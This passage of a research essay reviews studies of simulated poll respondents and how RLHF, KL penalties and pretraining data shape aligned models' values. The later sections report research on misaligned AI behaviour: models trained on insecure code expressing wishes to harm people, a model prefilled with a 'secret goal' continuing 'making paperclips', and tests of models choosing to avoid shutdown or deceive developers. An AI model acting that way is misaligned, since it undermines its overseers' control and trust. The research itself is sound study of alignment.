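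On a question about investments, the simulated answers followed the income stated in the prompt much more closely than people's real incomes. Among real respondents, those with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside their retirement accounts. The typical gap in the simulated answers was 51 points when the researchers grouped them by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when they grouped them by people's real incomes. Across all the Pew questions, the models reproduced 36% of real gaps by the first method and 12% by the second.

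This is a problem for pattern correspondence, Argyle and colleagues' criterion that backgrounds and attitudes should be linked in a model the same way they are among people. A model can reproduce a known link between income and share ownership from the word "income" and a number, while making almost no use of anything else the respondent said. That may be good enough for forecasting share ownership by income, but it is weaker evidence that the simulation represents the respondents.

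Wang, Shan and Ku tested whether the prompts contained too little information to reproduce the gaps. They trained an ordinary statistical model on other panel members' answers to each question, then gave it the same profiles and earlier answers that the language models had received. It missed 19% of the real gaps in the Pew data, compared with 55% for the language models, and the typical gap was 74% of its real size. The comparison favours the statistical model, which needs human answers to the question it predicts, but it shows that people's profiles and earlier answers contain usable information about their attitudes. Larger language models did better than smaller ones from the same family, but the best reproduced only about 60% of the gaps, against 82% for the statistical model.

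### Would richer personas help?

Defenders of simulated respondents can reply that prompting a model with a list of traits tends to produce stereotypes. Two people with the same age, race and party have lived different lives, and a model given more detail about those lives could produce different answers for each person.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford built generative agents, simulated people whose answers are each based on a two-hour interview with a real person. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*, Park's collaborator Michael Bernstein acknowledges that two hours cannot capture a whole person, but says the interview "does seem to be enough to gather a sense of your attitudes."

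The Stanford team built agents of over 1,000 people, and the agents reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng et al., 2025) describes as encouraging. Relative accuracy compares how well an agent matches a person's answers with how well the person repeats them two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers and an agent matches 68%, its relative accuracy is 68 ÷ 80 = 85%. The adjustment is reasonable because we shouldn't expect an agent to predict a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do.

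But a high score on individuals doesn't guarantee that groups keep their disagreements. Suppose that 68% of a group says yes to a question and that its members repeat their answers 80% of the time. A model that has every member say yes also scores 85% (68/80), even though it removes all disagreement within the group. The Stanford agents probably kept more of the disagreement, since they were given far more information than a group label, but the score alone can't confirm this.

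Peng and colleagues compared their digital twins with a generic persona. They built the twins from a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the twins predicted the responses of the people they were modeled on only slightly better than the generic persona did across 164 outcomes. DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory behind the dataset, says the twins did capture some of the relative differences between people. The twins therefore improve on a model that treats everyone alike, but the improvement is small given that people answered so many questions.

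Twins did poorly in other tests too. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* examines THESEUS, a system of simulated Americans. The system's average error was 6.6 points for overall results, but 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats, and it pulled every party's answers towards an even split. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Verasight has a commercial interest in the result because it is a polling firm with its own panel of human respondents. But Pew also found larger errors for some groups when it gave models its panel members' earlier answers.

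Invented details are not a substitute for interviewing a real person, and adding them to a persona can make simulated answers less accurate. Wang, Shan and Ku replaced real profiles with synthetic personas designed to match census statistics. When they expanded these from four facts to nine, including details such as occupation and city, errors for the population and its subgroups rose above those with no profile at all. DAPLab reports that richer persona descriptions can also make answers more progressive as well as less accurate, a problem it calls "blue-shift". A longer description gives a model more cues to react to, whether or not they are relevant to the person's opinion.

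The interview and twin results don't directly contradict each other. An interviewer can ask people to explain their views, and 500 multiple-choice answers may not reveal those reasons. The outcomes also differed, since the General Social Survey covers familiar attitudes, while the twins were tested on outcomes from 19 domains. A fair test would give the same model interviews, questionnaire answers and bare demographics from the same people, then check group averages, gaps between groups and spread within groups separately. It should include a base model, because the agents and twins so far have relied on post-trained ones. A base model might restore some of the missing disagreement, but more varied answers would help only if the model also assigned them to the right people.

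## Can simulated polls answer new questions, and can interviews correct them?

A simulated poll would be most useful on a question that nobody has asked yet, such as whether people support a policy announced this morning. But most researchers have tested models on questions that pollsters asked long ago, and the published answers may be in the models' training text. For example, pollsters have released thousands of results on Donald Trump's job approval. A model that comes close to the current figure may have learned how different Americans judge a president, or it may be repeating a figure from its training text.

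Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* points out that a test on past results cannot separate a model's skill from its memory of those results. Few tests avoid this problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies that compared models with people, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios. Argyle and colleagues' work on the 2020 election also avoids the problem, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019.

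It is usually hard to tell whether a model was trained on a survey's results. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini with the 2022 Cooperative Election Study on 84 political questions. The survey data came out in March 2023, seven months before the model's training cutoff. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the training text contained results for the exact groups they studied, but they can't rule out that it contained summaries of the survey.

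*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) asked 37 models to reproduce the published wording of a Lithuanian questionnaire. Twenty-two never produced anything close to it, so memorized wording does not explain why models' answers resembled those of real respondents. But a model that can't reproduce a question may still have been trained on a report of the results, or on the same questionnaire in English.

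### Much-polled and newer questions

Verasight's experiment with THESEUS, its system of simulated Americans, used the same method on familiar and unfamiliar questions. GPT-5.4 gave answer probabilities for 1,000 simulated people on 16 questions, and Verasight compared the totals with its own interviews. These are seven of the results:

| Question | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress people would vote for | 1.8 |
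| Trump's job approval | 2.1 |
| Whether military operations in Iran are a good use of tax money | 4.6 |
| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Tax cuts or social spending in the federal budget | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela | 12.8 |

The first two errors are about as large as the difference between two real polls of 1,000 people. The largest error was on the question about the strike on Venezuela, which happened in January 2026, after GPT-5.4's training data ended.

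Novelty can't fully explain the errors, because statehood for Washington, D.C. is an old debate and the error on that question was still 8.8 points. Verasight found that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and in the congressional vote. The simulated people's profiles included all three, so these questions would be fairly easy even for a model that had never read a poll. A model can score well on them by recalling past polls or by inferring answers from party loyalty, and neither helps much with a budget trade-off that most people have never considered.

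An earlier Verasight study used 52 questions on less political subjects, from health care to technology, and the average error was 14.5 points. When Verasight added current news that the model had missed to the prompts, accuracy fell on most questions, because the simulated people's answers all moved towards the national picture in the news. Combining GPT with Claude left the overall error almost unchanged. This may be because the models share many errors, which averaging doesn't remove. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the 37 models resembled one another about as closely as the typical model resembled real people, with similarity scores of 0.73 and 0.71.

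Errors in simulated polls would matter less if pollsters could tell in advance which answers were likely to be wrong. Gong and colleagues tried to predict GPT-4o mini's errors from the text of each question and the group being simulated. They had the model state percentages directly, which was more accurate than having it answer as individuals. On held-out questions, their regression explained 53% of the variation in the overall error and 69% of the variation in the error in spread. It explained only 27% of the variation in the error in a group's average answer, which matters most for a topline. When the model answered as individuals, the regression had no predictive power. All the questions came from one survey in one year, so the method has not been tested on events missing from the model's training data.

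### Predicting one answer from others

A harder test is to predict what a particular person thinks about one subject from what they have said about other subjects. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using a survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. They gave three models each respondent's answers to 28 questions and five demographic facts, and had the models predict the respondent's answers to 14 other questions.

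The best language model gave the exact answer 52% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 47% of the time. A random forest, an ordinary statistical model, was right 58% of the time after training on about 960 of the other respondents. The language model achieved roughly half of the random forest's improvement over guessing the most common answer, without training on any of those respondents' data.

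Accuracy again depended on party. The models averaged 67% on which party would do most for welfare, slightly better than the random forest. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, they averaged 23%, compared with 56% for the random forest. The question's 11-point scale makes an exact match harder, but the same scale applied to the random forest. Ku and colleagues suspected that safety training made the models evasive on a sensitive subject, so they removed the models' tendency to refuse. That raised one model's accuracy on the question from 12% to 19% but lowered another's from 28% to 19%, so the explanation remains doubtful.

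The study doesn't show how well models predict a whole population's opinion on a new question, because the prompts included the population's answer shares for calibration. The 14 questions were also new only in that the prompts left out each person's answers to them. The survey ended before these models appeared, so their training text could have included its results.

### Two forecasts of the 2026 midterms

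A model's training data can't include the result of an election that hasn't happened. Five weeks before the November 2026 midterms, Verasight froze its synthetic forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races. It created 1,000 personas per state, matched to the 2024 election results and to Pew's figures on party identification, and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how each persona would vote.

The synthetic forecasts of the margin between the two parties had a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Both methods favoured Republicans too much, by an average of 5.7 points for the synthetic forecasts and 3.8 for the polls. Without this average bias, the errors would be about 6 and 5 points, so a good part of the polls' advantage came from their smaller bias. The synthetic forecasts picked 9 of the 14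 winners, and the polls picked 10.

Verasight sells human surveys, so it has a stake in this result, and it also built the simulation that lost. A company that specialises in simulation might have done better. Fourteen races in one year are also a small sample, because errors in different states tend to go in the same direction. But Verasight committed to its forecasts in advance, and simulated respondents probably have their best chance on voting, because a person's party predicts their vote so well.

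A test by researchers who develop simulated polls wasn't encouraging either. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and news to read, then took them through the stages by which people are thought to answer a survey question. Their estimate for the 2026 House elections put Democrats 18.7 points ahead, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The added detail moved the estimate towards the Democrats, as the researchers had hoped, but much too far. They compared it with polls rather than the election result, so its error isn't directly comparable with Verasight's. But it leaned left and Verasight's leaned right, so it is hard to correct simulated polls by assuming they share the same bias.

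Models have done better at predicting experiments. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of 70 survey experiments in which predicted and real effects correlated at roughly 0.85, although the models overestimated the size of the effects. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) mentions new work by the economist Eva Vivalt in which models predicted the results of randomised trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. These experiments measure how much a treatment changes people's behaviour or answers. A model could predict that change correctly and still be wrong about how many people hold the opinion in the first place.

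### Is a poll a measurement or a forecast?

The computer scientist Ben Recht argues that much of the dispute over silicon sampling comes from confusing measurement with forecasting. A forecast predicts a quantity that will exist later, such as the number of ballots for a candidate. Forecasters can use any model that works, and they don't have to talk to voters. Some experts already predict elections from economic growth, presidential approval and incumbency. A measurement has to be tied to something that exists now, and Recht considers the share of likely voters who currently back a candidate far less real than a ballot count.

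The distinction is less clear in practice. Pollsters use models to weight their samples, and Recht suggests they could probably drop the interviews and still predict elections well. Recht also doubts that polls measure public opinion very well, because a yes or no doesn't show what the respondent meant by it. Someone who accepts both points could conclude that simulated and human polls are both just imperfect models.

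But interviews can detect a change in opinion that nobody expected. If a scandal turned a tenth of the public against a policy overnight, the answers in the next day's poll would change, even if the poll was badly wrong about the size of the shift. A model trained last year would give the same figure until somebody supplied it with new information, which would ultimately have to come from people.

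Measurements are also needed to check forecasts. An election forecast can be checked against a ballot count within weeks, but unless there is a referendum, the only way to check a forecast of opinion on a wealth tax is to ask people. Even an accurate forecast of opinion therefore depends on surveys for its credibility. Verasight makes a similar distinction, describing synthetic samples as predictions rather than measurements of public opinion.

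### Training a model on survey answers

One way to use interviews is to fine-tune a model on them, so it learns from representative surveys as well as from what people have posted online. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) collected 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and the answers 22 groups gave. They trained four base models to match each group's distribution of answers, penalizing them heavily for giving a low probability to an answer many people had chosen. They used base models because earlier work had found them better at this task than post-trained ones.

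They then tested the models on Pew questions left out of training and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3 70B, as Wasserstein distances on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Other Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Base model with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
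| After training on survey answers | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training reduced the error by 32% on the Pew questions and 40% on the General Social Survey, but the remaining error was still about three times as large as the difference between two samples of real people. Suh and colleagues estimate that training one of the smaller models on 25 times as much survey data would reduce the error to 0.07.

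Training also made the models respond to the group named in the prompt. Among real people, the further apart two groups are in education, the more their answers differ. Llama 2's predictions showed this pattern only after training, and they showed it even for education levels that were not in the training data.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, applied a similar method to 65 countries in the World Values Survey. They held back some countries and some questions to test how well the training carried over to them. With the base version of Llama 3 8B, similarity to the human answers in eight African countries rose from 0.77 to 0.86 on questions used in training, but only from 0.76 to 0.77 on new questions.

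Cao and colleagues also replaced the country in the prompt with one chosen at random, and nearly half of the model's average improvement remained. Much of what the model had learned was therefore how people everywhere tend to answer such questions, rather than how opinion differs between countries. They caution against using models to simulate survey results today, with or without this training.

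Suh and colleagues found much better transfer to new questions, perhaps because they trained on about 20 times as many questions. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that two models trained on 2.9 million responses had 26% and 30% less error than GPT-4o on unfamiliar experiments. But "new" in all this work mostly means absent from the extra training. The Pew questions in the table date from 2017 to 2021, so the base models' pretraining data could have included the results. Verasight notes that to simulate polls about a real news event, a developer would first have to run surveys about it to get the training data, which defeats the purpose of simulating them.

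### Correcting a simulated poll with interviews

The other repair, prediction-powered inference (PPI), corrects the model's total without changing the model. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the basic form of PPI is identical to an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976.

Suppose that a model predicts answers for a large set of profiles representing the population, and 62% of the predictions favour a policy. A pollster interviews 500 randomly chosen people, and the model predicts their answers too, without seeing them. It predicts that 60% of them are in favour, but only 51% say they are. The model was 9 points too high for the people whose real answers are known, so the pollster assumes that it was 9 points too high for everyone:

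corrected figure = 62% + (51% − 60%) = 53%

The correction works even if the model is inaccurate. If the predictions had been 20 points higher for both the population and the interviewees, the answer would still have been 53%. But the interviewees must be a random sample of the population, or a sample with known chances of selection. If people who refuse interviews hold different views, the corrected figure can be biased, just as an ordinary poll can.

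The formula can also start from the interviews:

corrected figure = 51% + λ × (62% − 60%)

The model's predictions suggest that the interviewees are 2 points less favourable to the policy than the population is, so the pollster adjusts the poll result upwards. The weight λ sets how much of this adjustment the pollster makes. With λ at 1, the result is 53%, as before, and with λ at 0, it is the ordinary poll result of 51%.

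The best weight depends on how well the model predicts which individuals say yes, measured by the correlation ρ between its predictions and their answers. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when predictions far outnumber interviews, n interviews with the best weight are about as precise as n ÷ (1 − ρ²) interviews without a model. If the predictions also vary as much as the answers do, the best weight is about ρ, and their variance formula implies that n interviews at full weight are about as precise as n ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ)) without a model.

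| Correlation | Corrected figure, best weight | What 500 interviews are worth, best weight | What 500 interviews are worth, full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51.6% | 549 | 357 |
| 0.7 | 52.4% | 980 | 833 |

With a correlation of 0.7, the model nearly doubles the effective sample size, and the margin of error falls from 4.4 points to 3.1. With a correlation of 0.3, it adds the equivalent of only 49 people, and the margin falls to 4.2. If the predictions of a model this weak are given full weight, the estimate is less precise than one from the interviews alone, because the prediction errors add more noise than information.

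The correlations in real surveys seem to be closer to 0.3. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction with 100 human answers on each of three subjects: what Americans eat, their standard of living compared with their parents', and the Supreme Court's impartiality. The tests used four models and four ways of generating answers. Without correction, the estimated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. With the best weight, the error fell to 3% to 5%. At full weight, it was 7% to 19%, and precision dropped by about a third or more.

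Most of the improvement came from the human answers. The best weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected figures were close to what the 100 human answers alone would have given. The largest gain in precision was 14%, which made 100 interviews equivalent to 114. Hullman and colleagues report a similar result for moral dilemmas, where adding 100,000 simulated decisions made 10,000 human ones equivalent to at most 11,275. By the formula above, both gains imply a correlation of about 0.35.

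Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction. An answer used for fine-tuning can't be reused for correction, because the model has already learned from it. The error was smallest when they used 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

A correction for the whole population doesn't necessarily correct each group. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one to the diet survey, errors shrank for six of the seven groups they examined, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. A pollster can correct each group separately, but only with enough interviews from each. The correction also changes only the overall estimate, not the individual simulated answers, so it doesn't help someone who wants simulated citizens to hold a discussion.

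### When does a successful test justify trusting the next answer?

Researchers often show that a model matches people on one set of questions and then use it on another set without correction. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and set out two conditions that would justify it.

The first is that the model's training text contains no questions from the range the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Otherwise the model's accuracy on the tested questions could overstate its accuracy on the rest. Companies rarely publish what their largest models were trained on, so outsiders can be confident that the questions are absent only when the training data is open or the questions appeared after the training cutoff.

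The second condition is that replacing people's answers with the model's leaves the quantity being estimated unchanged. Even highly accurate predictions can violate this condition, because the remaining errors may be related to what the researcher is studying. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, predictions were right 90% of the time, but 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher can't confirm this condition without human answers to the new questions, and would have little need for the model's answers after collecting them.

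A polling organisation could allow for memorised questions by listing all 1,000 questions it might want to ask, choosing 100 at random and putting them to real people. The model's average error on those 100 is a fair estimate of its average error on the other 900, even if the model has memorised some of the questions, because random selection doesn't favour the memorised ones. But this is only an average, so a particular answer could still be far off. The estimate also doesn't cover questions that weren't on the list, such as one about next month's news.

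Hullman and colleagues consider uncorrected simulations more acceptable in exploratory research, where a mistake does less harm because people will be asked later. In *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, Kristina Gligorić, one of Krsteski's co-authors, recommends using them to test draft questions. For example, a researcher could try several wordings of a question about eating fruit on simulated respondents to find ambiguities before a real survey begins. Using simulations to choose which hypotheses to test on people is riskier. In a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments, models produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people, so a researcher who relied on them could spend much of the interview budget on effects that don't exist.

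## How does the pretraining distribution already shape an aligned model?

The pretraining distribution can influence an AI system's values without anyone running a simulated poll. Developers build assistants by training base models further, and some methods penalise the new model for diverging from the original. How often people have written something can therefore affect an assistant's answers.

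### A penalty for moving away

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two steps. People first compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. This model gives each answer y a score, r(y). Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

If only the score mattered, the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Chasing the score alone can also lead a model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty, and train the model to maximise

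average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) over the answers π gives.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − β × log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) to be the same for every answer, which rearranges to

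π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Under the penalty, the best model's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. The symbol ∝ means that these products still have to be rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, and the second answer's reward is higher by 1. At β = 1, this difference multiplies the second answer's odds by e (about 2.718), from 20:80 to about 54:80, so its probability rises from 20% to about 40%. The table also shows the result when the second answer starts at only 1%.

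| Strength of penalty | Second answer's share, starting from 20% | Second answer's share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 40% | 3% |
| β = 0.5 | 65% | 7% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.6% |

With a weak penalty, the reward almost entirely determines how often the model gives each answer, while a strong penalty keeps an answer that was rare in the reference model rare even if it earns a higher reward. If the two answers have equal rewards, their proportions stay at 80 to 20 whatever the value of β, a result that *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also derives. The reference model therefore has the most influence where people's feedback gives neither answer a higher reward, which may include many questions they never considered.

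### Frequency as a prior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, which updates a belief on new evidence. The reference model is the prior belief, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the updated belief. They argue that this explains why the penalty works so well. It preserves the original model's fluency and variety, which maximising reward alone would destroy.

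But the word "prior" can mislead, because a prior of 80% here means that the reference model gives an answer 80% of the time, not that the answer is thought 80% likely to be true, as in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. The penalty treats an answer that is common because it is grammatical the same as one that is common because many writers held that opinion. When developers use the penalty to keep the model's grammar, they also keep the frequencies of opinion.

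The reference model's answer frequencies can outweigh raters' preferences. Researchers commonly train reward models on the assumption that the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer the second answer, its reward is higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41. With β = 1 and a reference model split 50/50, the trained model gives the second answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. With a reference model split 80/20 in favour of the first answer, it gives the second only 27% of the time, even though most raters prefer it.

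*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this an algorithmic bias inherited from the reference model. When the reference model is split 99 to 1, the bias can almost eliminate one side's preference. Removing the penalty doesn't protect minorities either, because the model then gives the majority's answer every time. In the 80/20 example, a β of about 0.23 would reproduce the raters' 60/40 split, but a different starting split would need a different β.

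### From the corpus to the reference model

The reference model is usually a version of the base model that has already been fine-tuned on example dialogues, rather than the base model itself. *WildTrace* (2026) shows this for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, where each stage of post-training starts from the result of the previous one.

The preference tuning in this sequence is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model but still needs a reference model. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the reward implied by DPO is β × log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)), which is the formula above solved for the reward. Some newer variants don't need a reference model.

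Corpus frequency therefore affects the fine-tuned model's answers indirectly. An opinion that appears in 20% of a base model's replies might appear in 5% or 60% of the fine-tuned model's, depending on the example dialogues. Fine-tuning also usually narrows the range of answers. The base model's 20% may also differ from the opinion's share of the corpus.

### Do developers still use the penalty?

Developers differ on whether to keep the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open method for training models to reason at length, drops it because such models have to move far from their starting point anyway. The paper contrasts this with RLHF, which aims to adjust behaviour without straying far from the initial model. Ettinger and colleagues also left the penalty out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, which covers general tasks as well as mathematics, and say this did not destabilise training. *DeepSeek-V3.2*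 (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, with little or none for mathematics.

The reference changes in DeepSeek's next model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialist models, then merging their abilities into one model by penalising its divergence from them. This pulls the final model towards specialists that have already been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, rather than towards a base model.

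Other developers replace the reference model several times during training with the latest version of the model being trained. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make training much more efficient. Replacing the reference also weakens the influence of the original frequencies. In the two-answer example, if each round reaches its optimum, ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. But answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions relative to each other, however many times the reference changes.

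The starting model still matters without the penalty. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to keep it close to the starting model. For answers that either pass or fail, the paper shows that under certain conditions training settles on the distribution closest to the starting model that contains only passing answers. If a model gives three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and only the third fails, that distribution gives the first two 67% and 33% of the time, which keeps their original two-to-one ratio.

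The starting model also determines which answers training has a chance to reward. In *WildTrace*, the model generates eight answers to each prompt. An answer with a probability of 20% has an 83% chance of appearing among them, but one with a probability of 1% has only an 8% chance. In a deliberately constructed case, Huang and colleagues prove that training can even make the best answer rarer for a long time while the average reward rises.

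Real training falls short of the ideal the formula describes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that two standard algorithms gained much less reward than the theoretical maximum at every tested distance from the base model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. The percentages in the worked example therefore show the direction of the influence but not its size in any particular assistant.

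### Feedback from pretrained models

The formula treats the reward as independent of the reference model, but developers usually build reward models from language models too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same preference data.

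Over 54 prompts, Llama-based reward models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based ones gave higher scores to words about relationships. The pretrained models' probabilities showed the same difference before any preference training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed with more data, but offsetting it took about 100,000 comparisons. A model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's reward models, trained by a method that preserves more of the base model, showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

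The test covers mostly one-word answers, which are very different from opinions on taxation or abortion. Still, it is good evidence that the base model can influence an assistant through both the reference model and the reward. It also counts against treating either base model as a neutral record of what people value, since the two should not have differed in this way if both reflected the same public.

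Developers also increasingly use language models to judge answers against written criteria. DeepSeek-V3.2's training includes a model that scores answers using detailed rubrics. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules with two kinds of learned reward model, and adds answers by human experts because training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose. A rubric may include criteria such as fairness or respect, but the judging model has to interpret those words, and it learned much of their meaning in pretraining. Christian and colleagues did not test judges of this kind, so it remains uncertain how much these judges' values depend on the base model.

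Human feedback isn't a representative sample of public opinion either. Korbak and colleagues note that most RLHF studies recruited paid raters only from the United States, or only from the United States and Southeast Asia. In two well-known projects, raters agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. A weaker penalty shifts influence from the corpus to these raters and the people who wrote their instructions, rather than to the public.

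### Which characters a model can play

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training settles on one of the many characters a base model can play, and each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. This suggests a way for pretraining to shape an aligned model that depends less on how common an opinion is.

The influence of pretraining would explain some strange results. Models trained to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm people, apparently because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The same training doesn't have this broad effect when the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its "secret goal", and it continued with "making paperclips". They think post-training is extremely unlikely to have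 encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

On this account, the corpus matters because a model learns from it which traits go together. Suppose that people who write patient, well-organised explanations online also tend to share certain political views. Training a model to explain things patiently could then make those views more likely, even if no rater judged a political answer. This might help explain why OpenAI's feedback-trained models seemed closer to educated and liberal Americans in Santurkar and colleagues' tests, but those tests can't separate this effect from the raters' influence.

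Some evidence for the account comes from inside the models. Marks and colleagues cite research that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that separates assistant-like characters from others. Base models have the same direction, which seems to represent helpful, professional people in them. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains, and a post-trained model represents some things that its base model does not.

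### Choosing the training text deliberately

If the corpus supplies the characters, developers can add ones they prefer. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One version used ordinary text, and another left out most writing about AI. Two more included AI-written documents, about 1% of the training text, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving well in one version and badly in the other.

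The researchers then gave each base model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. None of the added documents were written for the second set of scenarios.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
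| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so a tendency in the base model does not always affect the tuned model in the expected direction.

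These scenarios concern how an AI should behave, and the method might work less well on political opinions, which appear throughout the corpus. But a developer may need little text, since adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training produced most of the benefit. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend adding such role models and say that the company has already trained on similar material between pretraining and post-training. A base model's distribution can therefore include values that its developer chose and another AI wrote down.

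### Can developers remove the influence?

*Thomson* (2026) describes an attempt to replace the values that open-weight models express with those in the Public AI Constitution. The first stage finds a direction in a model's internal activity that separates value-laden answers from neutral ones, and edits the model's weights to remove that direction. The models scored substantially higher on agreement with the new values and lost almost no general ability. This suggests that developers can change some inherited values after pretraining, but it doesn't show that they can remove every association the model learned, especially on subjects the test didn't cover.

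An equal split between opinions would not be a neutral starting point either. It would give a view held by almost nobody the same weight as one held by almost everyone, and someone would have to decide which views to list. The alternatives discussed here, from new training text to a written constitution, all replace one source of influence with another that somebody has to choose.

So the pretraining distribution already has some influence on aligned models, and no public vote gave it that influence. Its existing influence doesn't justify the deliberate use of simulated opinion, though a supporter might argue that this would only make an existing practice explicit. Campaign donations also affect legislation, but that doesn't show that donors should have a greater say. Openness would be an improvement, since people could at least see which frequencies counted and object to them, but supporters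 would still have to justify counting them at all.

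## What is the case for using simulated citizens when values are aggregated?

Pretraining already influences assistants without anyone planning it, but deliberately using simulated citizens needs its own justification. Supporters can point to a shortage of real citizens. Developers train AI systems on judgments from paid annotators, who are few and don't resemble the public. Other fields have the same problem. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a kidney-exchange study in which 289 online workers compared eight types of patient, and their choices set the weights for breaking ties between possible transplants.

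There are also far more questions than any poll could ask. In *A proposal for importing society's values*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the examples of whether a chatbot should refuse to tell racist jokes and what it should say about abortion. Leike expects AI systems to face harder questions later, such as which research to pursue and which drugs are safe to approve. Even huge surveys cover few of these questions. The Moral Machine website collected 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million people, but only about 14 from each person, all about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed.

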